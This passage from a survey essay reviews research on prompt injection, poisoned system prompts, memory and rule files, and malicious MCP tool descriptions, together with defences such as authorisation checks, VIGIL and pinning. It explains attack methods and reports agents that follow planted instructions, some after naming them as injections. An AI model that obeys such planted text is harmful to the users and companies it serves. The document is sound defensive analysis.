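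The combined defences without the filter did better than this conclusion implies. Leaking a whole secret scores 0.30, and their worst leak scored 0.10, so no response contained a complete secret. A developer who cares only about the secrets would consider this configuration successful too.

Deep and colleagues also tested three models with their normal safety settings and no added defence. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 revealed all three secrets within 10 rounds, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 took up to 300. Each model attacked itself, so Claude's better result may partly reflect a weaker attacker. All three models also leaked the code in Nevan.

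Output filtering is still useful, since a user's arguments have no effect on a program that compares strings. But it is better to keep secrets out of the system prompt, as both papers recommend. A tool that needs an access key can store the key itself. The finance assistant's system prompt contains the paper merchant's account number, so the company should assume that anyone who can talk to the assistant can obtain that number.

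### Text that the user pastes in

In these experiments, the user is the attacker. None of them tests an honest user who pastes in a stranger's text, or who clicks a link that opens an assistant with the message already filled in, a technique seen in real incidents. Their success rates are therefore weak evidence of how often either attack would work.

Ye and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. They wrote 212 templates for injecting a command into a tool's output, where it should not carry the user's authority. The command told an agent to send a file to the attacker, and some templates stated that the command came from the user. Across 1,000 attempts, the attack succeeded more often when their probe of the model's activations rated the command as more user-like. This was true even among the templates that stated the command came from the user.

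A pasted command needs no such claim because it really is in the user's turn. It might therefore succeed at least as often, though this is only a guess. It could also succeed less often. Ye and colleagues' earlier result was that style affects a model's reading of roles more than markers do, so a model might treat a pasted web page as quoted material because it looks like a web page. A direct test would put the same text from a stranger in a tool's output and in the user's message, then compare how often the agent obeys it.

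PolicyGuard's rule about unconfirmed values could help here, because a verifier that followed it would flag the payment helper's account number whether the employee had invented the number or pasted it in good faith. The rule would be less useful against a bad instruction that contains no value to check, such as one to skip the usual comparison with the purchase order.

### Permission to follow a document

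Pasted text is dangerous because it is labelled as coming from the user even when someone else wrote it. If a user tells the agent to follow a document, an attack in that document can succeed even when its source is labelled correctly.

In *Semantic Overlays*, Penman (2026) found this weakness in a defence that marks untrusted text inside the model. Software around a model usually has to use words to tell the model where text came from, and an attacker can imitate those words. An overlay instead changes the numbers that represent the text as the model processes it. At every layer except the first, a small network computes a correction from the numbers for each marked token and adds it to them. Penman trained these networks so that the model would read marked text without carrying out instructions in it. The model's own weights stay the same, and nothing an attacker writes can add or remove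 a mark.

The overlay worked well against standard attacks on Qwen3.5-9B, a fairly small model. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 12.8% to 0% on AgentDojo and from 99.0% to 0.5% on AlpacaFarm, which plants instructions in the data for simple tasks. An attacker with access to the model's weights succeeded on 72% of 50 AlpacaFarm items, which fell to 14% after Penman trained the overlay against such attacks.

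Penman also had another model, GLM 5.2, look for weaknesses in an earlier version of the defence. GLM 5.2 received a description of it and ran 222 probes, each with a developer's instruction and a passage of text. It had to name a sign of success in advance, such as a particular web address in the answer. An attack counted only if this sign appeared with the overlay on and did not appear when the passage was replaced with a harmless one on the same topic.

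Passages that merely claimed authority never succeeded, even if they were presented as messages from the developer or labelled "trusted". In every successful attack, the developer had explicitly told the model to treat the passage as instructions, for example by following the steps in it. Penman compares this to writing server code that executes whatever a user submits. The paper doesn't report how many attacks succeeded, so it shows that the weakness exists but not how common it is.

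A model that never followed instructions in a document would be safer, but it couldn't help a user set up a printer from the manual. FIDES made this trade-off, as its failures on the banking tasks showed.

A developer could try to let the model follow the document's instructions with one exception. In one probe, the developer told the model to follow a procedure but never to produce a certain string, and the procedure led to that string. The results of six nearly identical versions split four to two. Penman points out that the overlay's training included no rules for which instruction should take precedence, and suggests training a model to handle limited delegation.

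The manager gives the same kind of mixed order when she tells the assistant to follow the payment instructions on each invoice but never to change an account number. She should not rely on the model to respect the exception. The monitor can enforce it by allowing payments only to accounts already on file.

### Checking what the user may do

None of this reliably stops the dishonest clerk. Stopping the clerk requires checking what they are entitled to do, regardless of what they have told the model. Surapani and colleagues distinguish authentication, which establishes who is making a request, from authorisation, which determines whether the request is allowed. A company may connect its agent to tools that some users have no right to use, so permission to talk to the agent should not include permission to do everything the agent can do.

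Surapani and colleagues argue for checking authorisation at every tool call, instead of giving the agent broad permission at the start. In the finance assistant, this could work as follows:

1. The clerk signs in, and the company's login system tells the host who the clerk is.
2. The model proposes a payment. The host attaches the clerk's identity to the call, in a field that the model cannot write.
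3. The payment tool looks up the clerk's rights in the company's records and refuses any payment that the clerk could not make without the assistant.

The clerk may convince the model that the manager approved the payment, but the tool will still refuse it, because nothing the clerk types affects the lookup. If a clerk and a manager sent the same message, a model couldn't tell the requests apart, but the tool could, because it also receives their identities.

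This protection disappears if the assistant uses its own account to make payments. The tool then checks only the assistant's payment rights, so the clerk can use the assistant as a confused deputy. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources but ran no experiments, so their paper does not measure how often such checks fail in practice. They report that few documented deployments reliably trace every consequential action to a person, keep it within what that person delegated, and let people contest it afterwards.

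A check on payments also does not protect secrets in the model's context, because the model can reveal them without calling a tool. The host has to apply the same principle earlier, by loading only data that the signed-in user may see.

Now suppose the finance manager, who has payment rights, pastes in the payment helper. The call is made under her identity, so the tool correctly confirms that she may make payments, and the money goes to the stranger. The tool doesn't check who wrote the account number or whether she noticed it. The same thing happens if she tells the assistant to follow a hostile invoice. A dishonest clerk without payment rights could also exploit hers by recommending the helper to her.

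The company can reduce this risk by restricting the manager's own rights, for example to payments below £5,000 to accounts already on file. The tool would then block a payment to the stranger, even if the manager requested it. But if she can also add new accounts through the assistant, the helper only has to include that step first.

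## Experiments with compromised system prompts

Checking the sender's permissions does not protect against an altered system prompt, because no user sent it. If an attacker replaces a paper merchant's account number in a finance assistant's system prompt with their own, the money will go to the attacker even when an honest employee with payment rights asks the assistant to pay the merchant.

A hostile invoice affects only the conversations in which the assistant reads it, but a single edit to the system prompt affects every user until somebody corrects it, because the host puts that prompt at the start of every conversation. Developers also train models to obey the system prompt over nearly everything else they read when the two conflict. The better this training works, the more useful the system prompt becomes to anyone who can edit it.

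The attacker must be able to change the system prompt. Extracting it, as in the previous section's experiments, only lets a user read it. A dishonest employee can change it, as has happened, and so can an intruder with an employee's password or the supplier of a ready-made prompt.

### Training models to obey the system prompt

Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, described how OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to rank instructions by source. The system message came first, then the user's message, with tool output last. The training used two kinds of example:

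- A language model split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into separate instructions. The researchers placed these at different ranks, and the model learned to answer as if the whole request had been in the system message.
- The lower-ranked text contradicted the system message or had nothing to do with it. The model learned to answer as if it had never seen that text, or to refuse if it could not proceed.

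Wallace and colleagues assumed that only the application's developer can write the system message. Their training improved the model's resistance to attacks by up to 63%, although the model also refused some harmless requests.

OpenAI's later work makes a similar assumption. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, use the same four ranks as the harmony format, with the provider's system message above the developer's. They define the ideal behaviour as a rule for narrowing down the model's possible responses. B₀ is the set of all responses, and Cᵢ is the set that satisfies the instructions of the role at rank i. Then:

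Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if at least one response is in both sets; otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁

In other words, the model follows a lower-ranked instruction only if it can do so without breaking a higher-ranked one.

This rule works against the company once an attacker has changed the merchant's account number in the developer's message, because the message then permits payments only to the attacker's account. An employee might notice the correct number on the invoice and tell the assistant to use it, but this conflicts with the developer's message, so under the rule the assistant ignores both the employee's instruction and the invoice's number. The developer could have told the assistant to stop and ask whenever two account numbers disagree, but the attacker could also delete that instruction.

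Guo and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good responses, to train GPT-5-Mini to follow higher-ranked instructions when lower-ranked text conflicts with them. A second model wrote the conflicting text, always in a low-ranked role, and a program checked whether each response obeyed the higher-ranked instruction. In a separate set of conversations where the user contradicted the developer, the model obeyed the developer in 95% of responses, up from 83% before training. Its score on an internal prompt-injection test rose from 44% to 100%.

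These improvements are valuable if the developer's message is genuine. Guo and colleagues did not test altered messages, but the model cannot detect who last edited the text. The training that makes it follow an honest developer's message when a hostile user contradicts it should therefore also make it follow a message altered by a dishonest editor over an honest user's requests.

Only the provider's system message outranks an edited developer message. When the two conflicted, the model obeyed the system message 86% of the time both before and after the training. The trained model was better at following a safety policy in the system message, with unsafe behaviour falling from 6.6% to 0.7%. Someone with access to that message could delete the policy, which would leave no hostile text for a detector to find.

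Other researchers have pursued the same goal with different methods. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) rewards a model for reasoning about whether the user's request conflicts with the system prompt. *HIPO* (2026) treats obedience to the system prompt as a constraint, then makes the response as useful to the user as that constraint allows.

Adding a rank above the developer is a more promising way to address this problem. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five levels, with the platform's rules at the top and the developer's system prompt second. A model that learned this ranking could refuse an edited prompt that broke a platform rule. The ranking would not protect the paper merchant's account number from such an edit, because no platform has a rule about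 it.

Models do not always obey the system prompt. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) describes the hierarchy as brittle because a model can give more weight to a user's request. An employee's correction might therefore occasionally override a compromised system prompt, but the company can hardly rely on this.

### Poisoning every conversation

Most attack research puts the hostile text outside the system prompt. In *System Prompt Poisoning*, Guo and Cai (2025) instead gave the attacker control of the system prompt and tried four attack strategies. They tested ordinary language models and reasoning models on mathematics, coding, logic and language tasks.

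The attacks worked across these tasks and did not require a jailbreak. This is unsurprising, since safety training mainly targets dangerous content, and a wrong answer to a sum is not dangerous in itself.

Guo and Cai also examined whether users could protect themselves with better prompts. The attacks still worked when the user asked for chain-of-thought reasoning, in which the model works through a problem step by step. Poisoning also reduced the benefit of chain-of-thought and of retrieval, which supplies the model with relevant documents. A user who gets a bad answer may well ask for more careful reasoning, but the model will still reason from the same poisoned instructions.

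### A prompt that fails only on chosen questions

*PARASITE* (Pham and Le, 2025) studies system prompts that work normally except on questions the attacker has chosen, since an assistant that gives bad answers to everyone will soon attract complaints. In the paper's threat model, the attacker uploads the prompt to a public marketplace, perhaps as a history tutor, and a user downloads and installs it. The attacker can query the target model but cannot see or change its weights. The marketplace may run safety filters.

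Pham and Le produced each prompt in two stages. First, a language model repeatedly rewrote a draft so that it would lead to wrong answers to the target question and right answers to others. A program then tried small changes to individual words, including synonyms and typing errors, and kept those that helped. The process cost about $2 per target question.

The resulting prompt may look harmless. One example was only a request for precise, direct answers without unnecessary detail, and included a misspelling. With this prompt, the small open model DeepSeek-7B identified the physicist Christian Doppler as German. It had correctly identified him as Austrian with an earlier draft.

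The researchers chose target questions that each model had answered correctly with an honest prompt. They then tested the poisoned prompts on new wordings of these questions and on 1,000 ordinary questions. They scored the answers with F1, which measures how closely the words of an answer match the reference answer, from 0 for no overlap to 100 for a perfect match. A successful attack lowers the score on the target questions without affecting the score on the ordinary ones.

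| Model | Target questions, honest prompt | Target questions, poisoned prompt | Ordinary questions, honest prompt | Ordinary questions, poisoned prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | 100.0 | 28.2 | 52.1 | 44.0 |
| Llama 3.1 | 99.8 | 27.5 | 64.3 | 45.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 96.5 | 32.7 | 85.0 | 66.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.5 | 34.9 | 56.7 | 50.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 99.3 | 52.4 | 68.2 | 71.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 99.6 | 69.5 | 69.2 | 61.0 |

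The paper's headline figure, a fall of up to 70% on targeted queries, matches the results for small open models. The fall was 47 points for GPT-4o mini and 30 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, each tested on only ten target questions. The claim that ordinary performance hardly suffers is also overstated, since two of the models lost 18 or 19 points. Someone who compared the poisoned prompt with an honest one might have noticed those losses, but would have found none on GPT-4o mini, where the ordinary score rose slightly.

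Making a model give one particular wrong answer is harder. Pham and Le tested this with questions about common misconceptions, where a higher score means the model gave the attacker's answer more often. The poisoned prompt raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 41.5 to 73.0 when the model had to choose between two options, but only from 58.6 to 62.2 when it answered in its own words, because it often gave the wrong answer even with an honest prompt. The paper reports a score of 84.0 when GPT-3.5 Turbo answered in its own words, but another table gives identical figures for Qwen2.5-7B, so this may be a copying error.

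Four standard filters each flagged at most about 7% of PARASITE's prompts: GPT-5 as a general judge, GPT-5 as a grammar checker, Llama Guard, and Microsoft's Azure content filter. By comparison, GPT-5 flagged about 81% of the prompts from an older attack, which contained obvious gibberish. A stricter grammar check would wrongly reject many legitimate prompts, because the system prompts of real products often contain mistakes too.

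Pham and Le also had GPT-4o mini clean up the poisoned prompts. Correcting the typing errors made little difference on DeepSeek-7B. The score for the attacker's answer fell from 58.9 to 55.8 when the model chose between two options. Thorough rewording reduced Qwen2.5-7B's score from 73.0 to 64.3 with two options, and from 62.2 to 58.4 when it answered in its own words. The honest prompt scored 58.6 in the latter test, so rewording may have removed the entire effect there, although Pham and Le treat the 58.4 as evidence that the attack survives rewording. Rewording also made the model worse at ordinary questions, where its score fell from 41.6 to 22.8.

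These experiments used single questions and no tools, so they do not show that a similar prompt could redirect a payment. They also included no human reviewers, who might spot something the filters missed, although a request for precise answers would probably not look suspicious.

Pham and Le presented their work at a conference in July 2026, but they tested models that have since been superseded, as did Guo and Cai. Nobody appears to have repeated either set of tests on models released in 2026. Newer models may be less sensitive to odd wording, which would weaken PARASITE. But an edited account number works if the model simply follows its system prompt, and newer models are unlikely to do that less. Pham and Le's tests on Qwen2.5 models of different sizes also suggest that better models can help the attacker. The attack worked even on the larger models, which answered ordinary questions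 better under the poisoned prompt. Pham and Le attribute this to better instruction-following.

### Rule files, skills and memory

Agents also load other text as standing instructions. Coding agents read rule files, which record how a project's developers want the work done, and skills, which are packaged instructions for particular tasks. Many assistants store memories of earlier conversations.

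An agent can often write to these files itself, so an ordinary injection may be enough to change them, as in the SpAIware attack on ChatGPT's memory. *Bad Memory* (2026) tests two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, in a setup where this can happen. Each agent starts with memory, behaviour and knowledge files, and any changes it makes to them in one session carry over to the next.

Planted instructions can remain effective through several unrelated tasks. *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026) tested rules planted in agents' memories that led them to leak private data when a particular request appeared. Before making that request, the researchers gave the agents up to five harmless question-answering tasks that involved outside sources. In several settings, the attack still had a high success rate after all five, and the rate showed no general decline as the number of tasks increased.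 As with PARASITE, someone who checked the agent's behaviour between the attack and the trigger might see nothing wrong.

*MemoryDojo* (2026) found that poisoned text affected later tasks in all five memory systems it tested. Its two measures of this effect varied widely, with maximums of 45.7% and 21.0%. Across four language models, A-MEM and Memora were consistently among the more vulnerable systems, while Graphiti was the least vulnerable. A developer can therefore reduce the risk by replacing a memory system with a less vulnerable one.

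A poisoned rule file might work more reliably for an attacker than a poisoned memory. Memory software usually retrieves only the entries that seem relevant to the current task, but an agent that loads a rule file in full reads the hostile instruction every time.

An attacker can also get text into a privileged position without editing any stored file. *Confused ChatGPT* (2026) describes an attack through the outside apps that users connect to ChatGPT. A documented function lets every connected app add a message to the conversation. A malicious app can use this function to plant text that stays for the rest of the session and later affects how ChatGPT uses a different, legitimate app. Undocumented settings could also hide the planted text from the user and give it system priority, the level that hierarchy training teaches models to trust most. The attack worked without these settings.

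### Protecting prompts and rule files

Access control would stop most employees from changing the merchant's account number, but not the person whose job is to update the numbers or someone who has stolen that person's password. The company could require a second person to review each change, but a new account number looks as plausible as the old one. The reviewer would have to call the merchant, using a phone number the company already had, to confirm the change.

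A version history records who changed the text and when. It would help the company trace the theft and restore the correct number, but it prevents nothing unless someone checks it before the next payment. It also makes long prompts practical to review after each update, because a reviewer can read only the lines that changed. *Hidden in Memory* (2026), a study of attacks on agents' memories, used a reconstruction of Claude's system prompt that was 5,348 lines long. Reviewing changes does not help if a prompt from a marketplace was malicious from its first version.

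Testing the assistant's behaviour can reveal problems that are not visible in the system prompt's text. After each change to the prompt, the company could run a trial payment to every supplier with the real payment tool disconnected, then compare the account numbers with its own records. This would catch the edited number because the company has few enough suppliers to test them all. It could miss an instruction that applies only to invoices above £10,000, unless the testers tried an invoice that large. A general assistant is much harder to test because its users can ask about anything, and PARASITE can target a single question that the testers did not think of.

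A digital signature lets the host confirm that a prompt is exactly the text that someone approved. If an intruder changes a single digit without the signing key, the check fails and the host can refuse to load the prompt. As with the signed software packages, however, a valid signature doesn't mean the text is safe. A dishonest employee with the key can sign a prompt containing the attacker's account number, and an honest reviewer will sign a PARASITE prompt if they see nothing wrong with it. Unless the host also checks that it has the latest version, someone could restore a signed prompt from last year that contains an account the merchant no longer uses.

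Signatures work best for text that rarely changes. An agent's memory changes constantly, and if the host automatically signs whatever the agent saves, injected instructions get valid signatures too. Checking the system prompt at the start of a conversation also wouldn't catch text that a connected app adds later.

If the payment tool used a separate list of suppliers' account numbers, as the policy engine did in the SecureClaw example, an edited system prompt could no longer redirect the payment. An attacker could still target the list, but it is easier to protect than a system prompt, where an account number can be anywhere in the text. Each account number in the list has its own field, so software can block any change to that field until a second employee has confirmed it with the supplier.

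This protects only the payment. Someone could also edit the system prompt so that the assistant reports the merchant's unpaid invoices as already settled. The assistant would then make no payment, so the tool would have nothing to check, and the company might not discover the problem until the merchant called to ask for its money.

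## Experiments with adversary-controlled tools

A separate list of suppliers' account numbers protects the company only if the tool that reads it is honest. An adversary's control over a tool can include any of five powers:

- Writing content that an honest tool returns, such as a hostile invoice in the mailbox that the assistant reads.
- Writing the tool's description.
- Choosing each reply after seeing the query.
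- Running code that does something other than what the description says.
- Changing any of these after the company has approved the tool.

Most published defences deal with an attacker's power to write the content a tool returns. All the main families of defence apply to this power, because the attacker's text arrives through a channel the designers already distrust. Hierarchy training gives tool output the lowest rank, detectors can scan it, FIDES can hide it from the main model, CaMeL writes its plan before reading it, and a monitor can refuse harmful calls. A firm that supplies a tool usually has the other four powers as well, and each of them defeats some of these defences.

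### Instructions in a tool's description

A tool's description outranks its output, so training a model to respect the ranking helps whoever wrote the description. FIDES trusts descriptions, so it does not restrict them. A planner like CaMeL's has to read them to know which tools it can use, and so does the model that writes Progent's policies. The host can still scan a description when it registers the tool, and a monitor can enforce rules that do not depend on the description, such as a fixed list of accounts.

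Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *MCPTox*, tested how often models obey such instructions. They took 353 real tools from 45 working MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools to agents. In each test, they added a poisoned tool to a server's list and gave the model an ordinary request. The current version of the benchmark has 1,348 malicious cases, up from 1,312 in an earlier count. The poisoned descriptions used three designs:

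- The tool imitates a useful function, and its description tells the model to call a more powerful tool first.
- The tool poses as a background check that requires some other action before, for example, any file operation.
- The description changes a detail of a legitimate call, such as the recipient of an email.

An attack counted as successful if the model called a legitimate tool to carry out the harmful action. The attack success rate, as a share of valid responses, averaged 36.5% across 20 model settings. It was 72.8% for o1-mini, 61.8% for GPT-4o mini, 34.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 5.1% for Qwen3-14B with its reasoning mode off. Models almost never refused, and the highest refusal rate, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was below 3%.

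Most of the failed attacks failed because the model ignored the description, but in 18.9% of failures the model called the poisoned tool itself. Wang and colleagues did not count this as a success because it was not stealthy, but an adversary who also controls the tool's code probably would.

Changing a detail of a legitimate call worked best, with an average success rate of 46.7%. For the finance assistant, this would mean sending the caterer's payment to a different account. A monitor that checks only whether the task needs the payment tool would allow the call, but one that compares the account with a fixed list would block it.

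Text that works as an injection in a tool's output may not work in its description. Wang and colleagues moved payloads from InjecAgent, a benchmark of attacks in tool outputs, into tool descriptions. Against Qwen3-8B with reasoning on, these succeeded 0.1% of the time, compared with 41.8% for MCPTox's own attacks. With reasoning off, the rates were 0.0% and 14.0%. This is probably because a tool's output is the last thing the model read, whereas a description is one of many and needs to specify when its instruction applies. InjecAgent's payloads don't specify this because they contain only the malicious action.

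This finding comes from one small model, and the comparison does not include the same payloads in tool outputs on that model. It is still a good reason not to assume that a defence tested on AgentDojo or InjecAgent will work against hostile tool descriptions.

### Poisoned tools that the agent never calls

The descriptions in MCPTox were partly handwritten. *MCP-ITP* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) automated the writing of descriptions for 548 of MCPTox's cases. One language model wrote candidate descriptions, a second judged whether each looked malicious, and a third acted as the agent on sample requests. The first model then used their feedback to improve the descriptions, for up to three rounds.

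The attack aimed to make the agent call a powerful legitimate tool without ever calling the poisoned one. In the paper's example, a user asks the agent to read a file, but it overwrites a private key. The success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo rose from 48.2% with MCPTox's descriptions to 84.2%, the highest result. On DeepSeek-V3 it rose from 44.8% to 78.4%, but on DeepSeek-R1 only from 66.0% to 66.7%. Li and colleagues ran each setting once, so small differences mean little.

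The new descriptions were also harder to detect. The scanner AI-Infra-Guard, running on o1-mini, flagged 17.2% of MCPTox's descriptions but only 1.0% of the new ones. A second detection method flagged 77.4% of MCPTox's descriptions and 31.4% of the new ones.

These attacks defeat any defence that watches only the suspicious tool, because that tool does nothing. Running it in a sandbox, which restricts what a program can access, fails for the same reason. A monitor that grants permissions for each task still applies, since a request to read a file does not require permission to overwrite one.

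The host could also restrict what a tool description may cover. Under Louck and colleagues' rule for software packages, publishers may describe only their own package. A similar rule would let a tool's description explain that tool but not when to call another. This would exclude all three of MCPTox's designs, but also some useful advice, such as a note that a booking tool needs a flight number from the search tool.

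### Newer models and the software around them

Wang and colleagues concluded that more capable models are often more susceptible, because they follow instructions better. Their evidence is strong for reasoning, since turning it on raised the attack success rate by 22 to 35 percentage points in all four sizes of Qwen3. It is weaker for model size, because the 14B model was less vulnerable than the 8B and the 235B less vulnerable than the 32B.

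Tests on newer models contradict the general claim. In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) ran 45 attack scenarios against 18 models, which they connected to tools through 11 frameworks (libraries for building agents) and directly through OpenAI's API. Most scenarios used tool descriptions, but others used replies, notifications or tools that changed later.

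The attack success rate was 0.4% for Claude Fable 5, 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 49.7% for Amazon Nova Pro. Opus 4.8 explicitly refused and cited the poisoned description in 223 of 530 tests, a much higher refusal rate than those in MCPTox. Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes identified the attack as a prompt injection and then carried it out anyway, so a model saying it has noticed an attack is poor evidence that it will resist.

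All 18 models faced the same 45 scenarios. An attacker who tailored a description to Fable 5 might do better than 0.4%.

This study ran the tools and checked whether stolen data reached a server, whereas MCPTox recorded only the calls that models tried to make. Of the tests, 22.9% counted as successful attacks. In 64.9% of these, the only evidence was that the agent had issued the attacker's call. In another 23.0%, the agent contacted the attacker's server. In the remaining 12.1%, or about 3% of all tests, the server received a secret.

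The frameworks gave little protection. Nine of them had attack success rates between 23% and 26%, and none had a deliberate defence against poisoned descriptions. Two had lower rates because of features not intended as defences. Pydantic AI rejects tools with duplicate names, which reduced its rate to 16.6%, and AG2 restricts how it executes calls, which reduced its rate to 4.6%. Shaikh and Montaruli also built a scanner for suspicious patterns in descriptions. It rejected 20 of the 45 scenarios and wrongly rejected 7.2% of 125 harmless descriptions.

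Finished applications add features that frameworks lack, such as approval dialogs. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven MCP clients, the applications that connect a user's model to tools, against four poisoned tools. These tried to read sensitive files, log the user's activity, create a phishing link and run a remote script.

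| Client | Reading files | Logging | Phishing link | Remote script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop | blocked | partial | blocked | blocked |
| Cursor | succeeded | succeeded | succeeded | succeeded |
| Cline | blocked | blocked | blocked | succeeded |
| Continue | blocked | blocked | partial | blocked |
| Gemini CLI | partial | blocked | blocked | blocked |
| Claude Code | partial | blocked | blocked | blocked |
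| Langflow | partial | partial | blocked | partial |

Huang and colleagues' experiment cannot establish their conclusion that the choice of client matters more than the choice of model, because the clients did not all use the same model. Most used Claude Sonnet 4.5, but Cursor used several models, Gemini CLI used Gemini 2.5 Pro and Langflow used Claude Opus 4. They also attribute several blocked attacks to the model's own refusal. Shaikh and Montaruli ran the same models in every framework, so their finding that resistance comes from the model is more reliable, at least for frameworks.

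The clients' approval dialogs were less useful than they might seem. Some showed every detail of a call, but the user had to scroll sideways to read long values, so stolen text could be out of view. The tests took place in November 2025, and the clients may have changed since.

Users may also miss an attack because the agent still completes their tasks. *When the Manual Lies* (2026) tested 32 poisoned tools on eight older models. Against GPT-4o, attacks that ran commands succeeded 98% of the time, while the agent completed 99% of the users' own requests.

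Better models also help less against attacks that do not depend on the wording of a tool's description. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) compared GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with three newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The average success rate of one attack based on wording fell from 35% on the older models to 17% on the newer ones. Two attacks that relied on which tools were present succeeded every time on the older models, and 94% and 100% of the time on the newer ones.

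### VIGIL: checking calls before committing to them

Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *VIGIL*, designed a defence that distrusts both a tool's description and its output. It works as follows:

1. A language model reads only the user's request and writes an outline of the task and a set of constraints. For a travel booking, these might allow payments to merchants but not to private individuals.
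2. A sanitiser rewrites descriptions and tool replies as neutral statements, removing commands and claims of urgency.
3. The agent proposes several possible courses of action without carrying any of them out.
4. A verifier, also a language model, checks each proposal against the constraints, then asks whether it is a necessary step towards the user's goal.
5. The agent carries out a proposal that passes both checks. If a proposal fails, the agent tries another.

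The order matters because the constraints, unlike CaMeL's plan, exist before any tool's text reaches the agent.

To test VIGIL, Lin and colleagues built SIREN, a benchmark with 496 tools and 959 attacks delivered through tool descriptions, results and error messages. They also used 949 ordinary injections from AgentDojo. The table gives the share of attacks that achieved the attacker's goal when the agent ran on Qwen3-max.

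| Attack | No defence | CaMeL | VIGIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description gives a direct order | 88.5% | 44.8% | 16.1% |
| Description invents a prerequisite | 71.2% | 20.1% | 1.1% |
| Description makes the tool sound better than its rivals | 65.4% | 25.1% | 24.0% |
| Result contains an instruction | 75.4% | 30.5% | 0.0% |
| Error message contains a false recovery procedure | 67.3% | 0.0% | 3.3% |
| All 959 tool attacks | 73.8% | 25.3% | 8.1% |
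| Ordinary AgentDojo injections | 38.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

CaMeL stopped every ordinary injection but only about two-thirds of the tool attacks that worked without a defence. Given its assumptions, this is expected for attacks that use tool descriptions. Its 30.5% figure for instructions in tool results is odd, because CaMeL's planner never reads results. It may be partly due to how Lin and colleagues set up CaMeL or counted successes.

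VIGIL was much better than CaMeL overall, but not against descriptions that merely made a tool sound attractive. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, 38.0% of those attacks succeeded against VIGIL and 37.4% against CaMeL. Such a description contains no command for the sanitiser to remove, and choosing the better of two tools is consistent with the user's goal. The verifier cannot detect that the advertised features are false.

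VIGIL also reduced task completion when there was no attack, from 79.6% to 74.5% on Qwen3-max and from 65.3% to 40.8% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The paper calls the second drop moderate, which seems like an understatement. Under attack, the agent with VIGIL completed the user's task safely in 27.5% of cases on Qwen3-max, compared with 16.0% for the undefended agent and 11.7% for CaMeL. An attacker who only wants to stop the agent from completing its task would therefore still usually succeed.

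When Lin and colleagues removed the verifier, the success rate of tool attacks rose from 8.1% to 45.1%. The defence therefore depends heavily on a language model's judgement. It also assumes that the user's request is genuine, so if a user pasted a stranger's "payment helper" into the request, it would influence the constraints. Lin and colleagues also acknowledge that fixed constraints do not suit open-ended tasks in which the agent discovers its next goal as it works.

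### Replies chosen after seeing the query

A tool's operator can give each caller a different answer, whereas a planted email is the same for every reader. If the assistant asks a search tool about "overdue £40,000 invoice from the paper merchant", the operator learns about the debt and can invent a result that mentions it. Dongol's proofs exclude tools like this.

An adversary may not need to run the tool. *COPEX* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on MCP, includes cases where someone intercepts and alters the messages between an agent and its tools.

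Testing the tool in advance becomes unreliable, because the operator can answer the test queries honestly. Defences that isolate returned text still apply, since a tailored reply is untrusted text too. FIDES's rule on permitted readers also applies, because it checks who will receive the data before the query is sent. The rule works only if the developer has listed the tool's operator among the recipients and labelled the invoice as confidential.

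### Code that does something else

*MalTool* (2026) describes tools that do their advertised job while also sending the user's prompts to an attacker or deleting files. The attacker only needs to upload such a tool to a public marketplace and wait for someone to install it.

Detectors and hierarchy training do not help here, because the harm is in a program that the model never reads. Monitors and exact approvals do not help either, because they check only the request. In an example from *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026), a shopping agent places a legitimate order, and the tool redirects it to the attacker's address. The tool then returns a false confirmation, so the agent continues as if the order had gone through.

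If the tool runs on the company's own computer, a sandbox can still limit which files the tool reads and which network addresses it contacts, regardless of its description. Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *AgentKernel* that agents need this kind of control as well as checks on requests. Software that inspects a call's parameters cannot restrict a second program that the tool starts, and limits on file and network access cannot detect an injected instruction in the tool's reply, because the reply is well-formed data. *AgentKernel* proposes a single system that links each permission to what the tool's code may do.

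Even a perfect sandbox has to let a tool do its job. The payment tool needs access to the bank, so the sandbox cannot prevent it from sending £400 to the wrong account. If the tool runs on the supplier's own servers, the company cannot sandbox it and can only limit what the company sends to those servers.

### Changes after approval

An adversary can also supply a harmless tool, wait until people rely on it, and then make it malicious. Security researchers call this a rug pull. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *MCPXKIT*, a toolkit of 31 attacks on MCP, that a rug pull gets past reviews of the original code because the malicious behaviour appears only after installation.

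Any defence that relies on a past judgement, such as a scan at registration, a reviewer's approval or a "trusted" label that a developer assigned months earlier, stops applying. Defences that check each call against independent rules still work.

One remedy is to pin the description. The host stores a copy of the approved text, or a short code computed from it, and refuses to load the tool if the text changes. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP, notes that the protocol does not require servers to prove their identity or the integrity of their content. It recommends digital signatures and packages identified by their exact contents. A signature alone would not stop a rug pull by the tool's own supplier, who can sign the new version too, so the host also has to require fresh approval for every change.

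When a tool is installed on the company's computer, pinning the exact package prevents its code from changing. With a remote tool, the host can pin only the description, and the tool's operator can still replace the code without changing the description.

### A supplier-lookup tool that returns a false number

Suppose the lookup tool has an accurate description and has never broken any rule, but now returns the attacker's account number instead of the caterer's.

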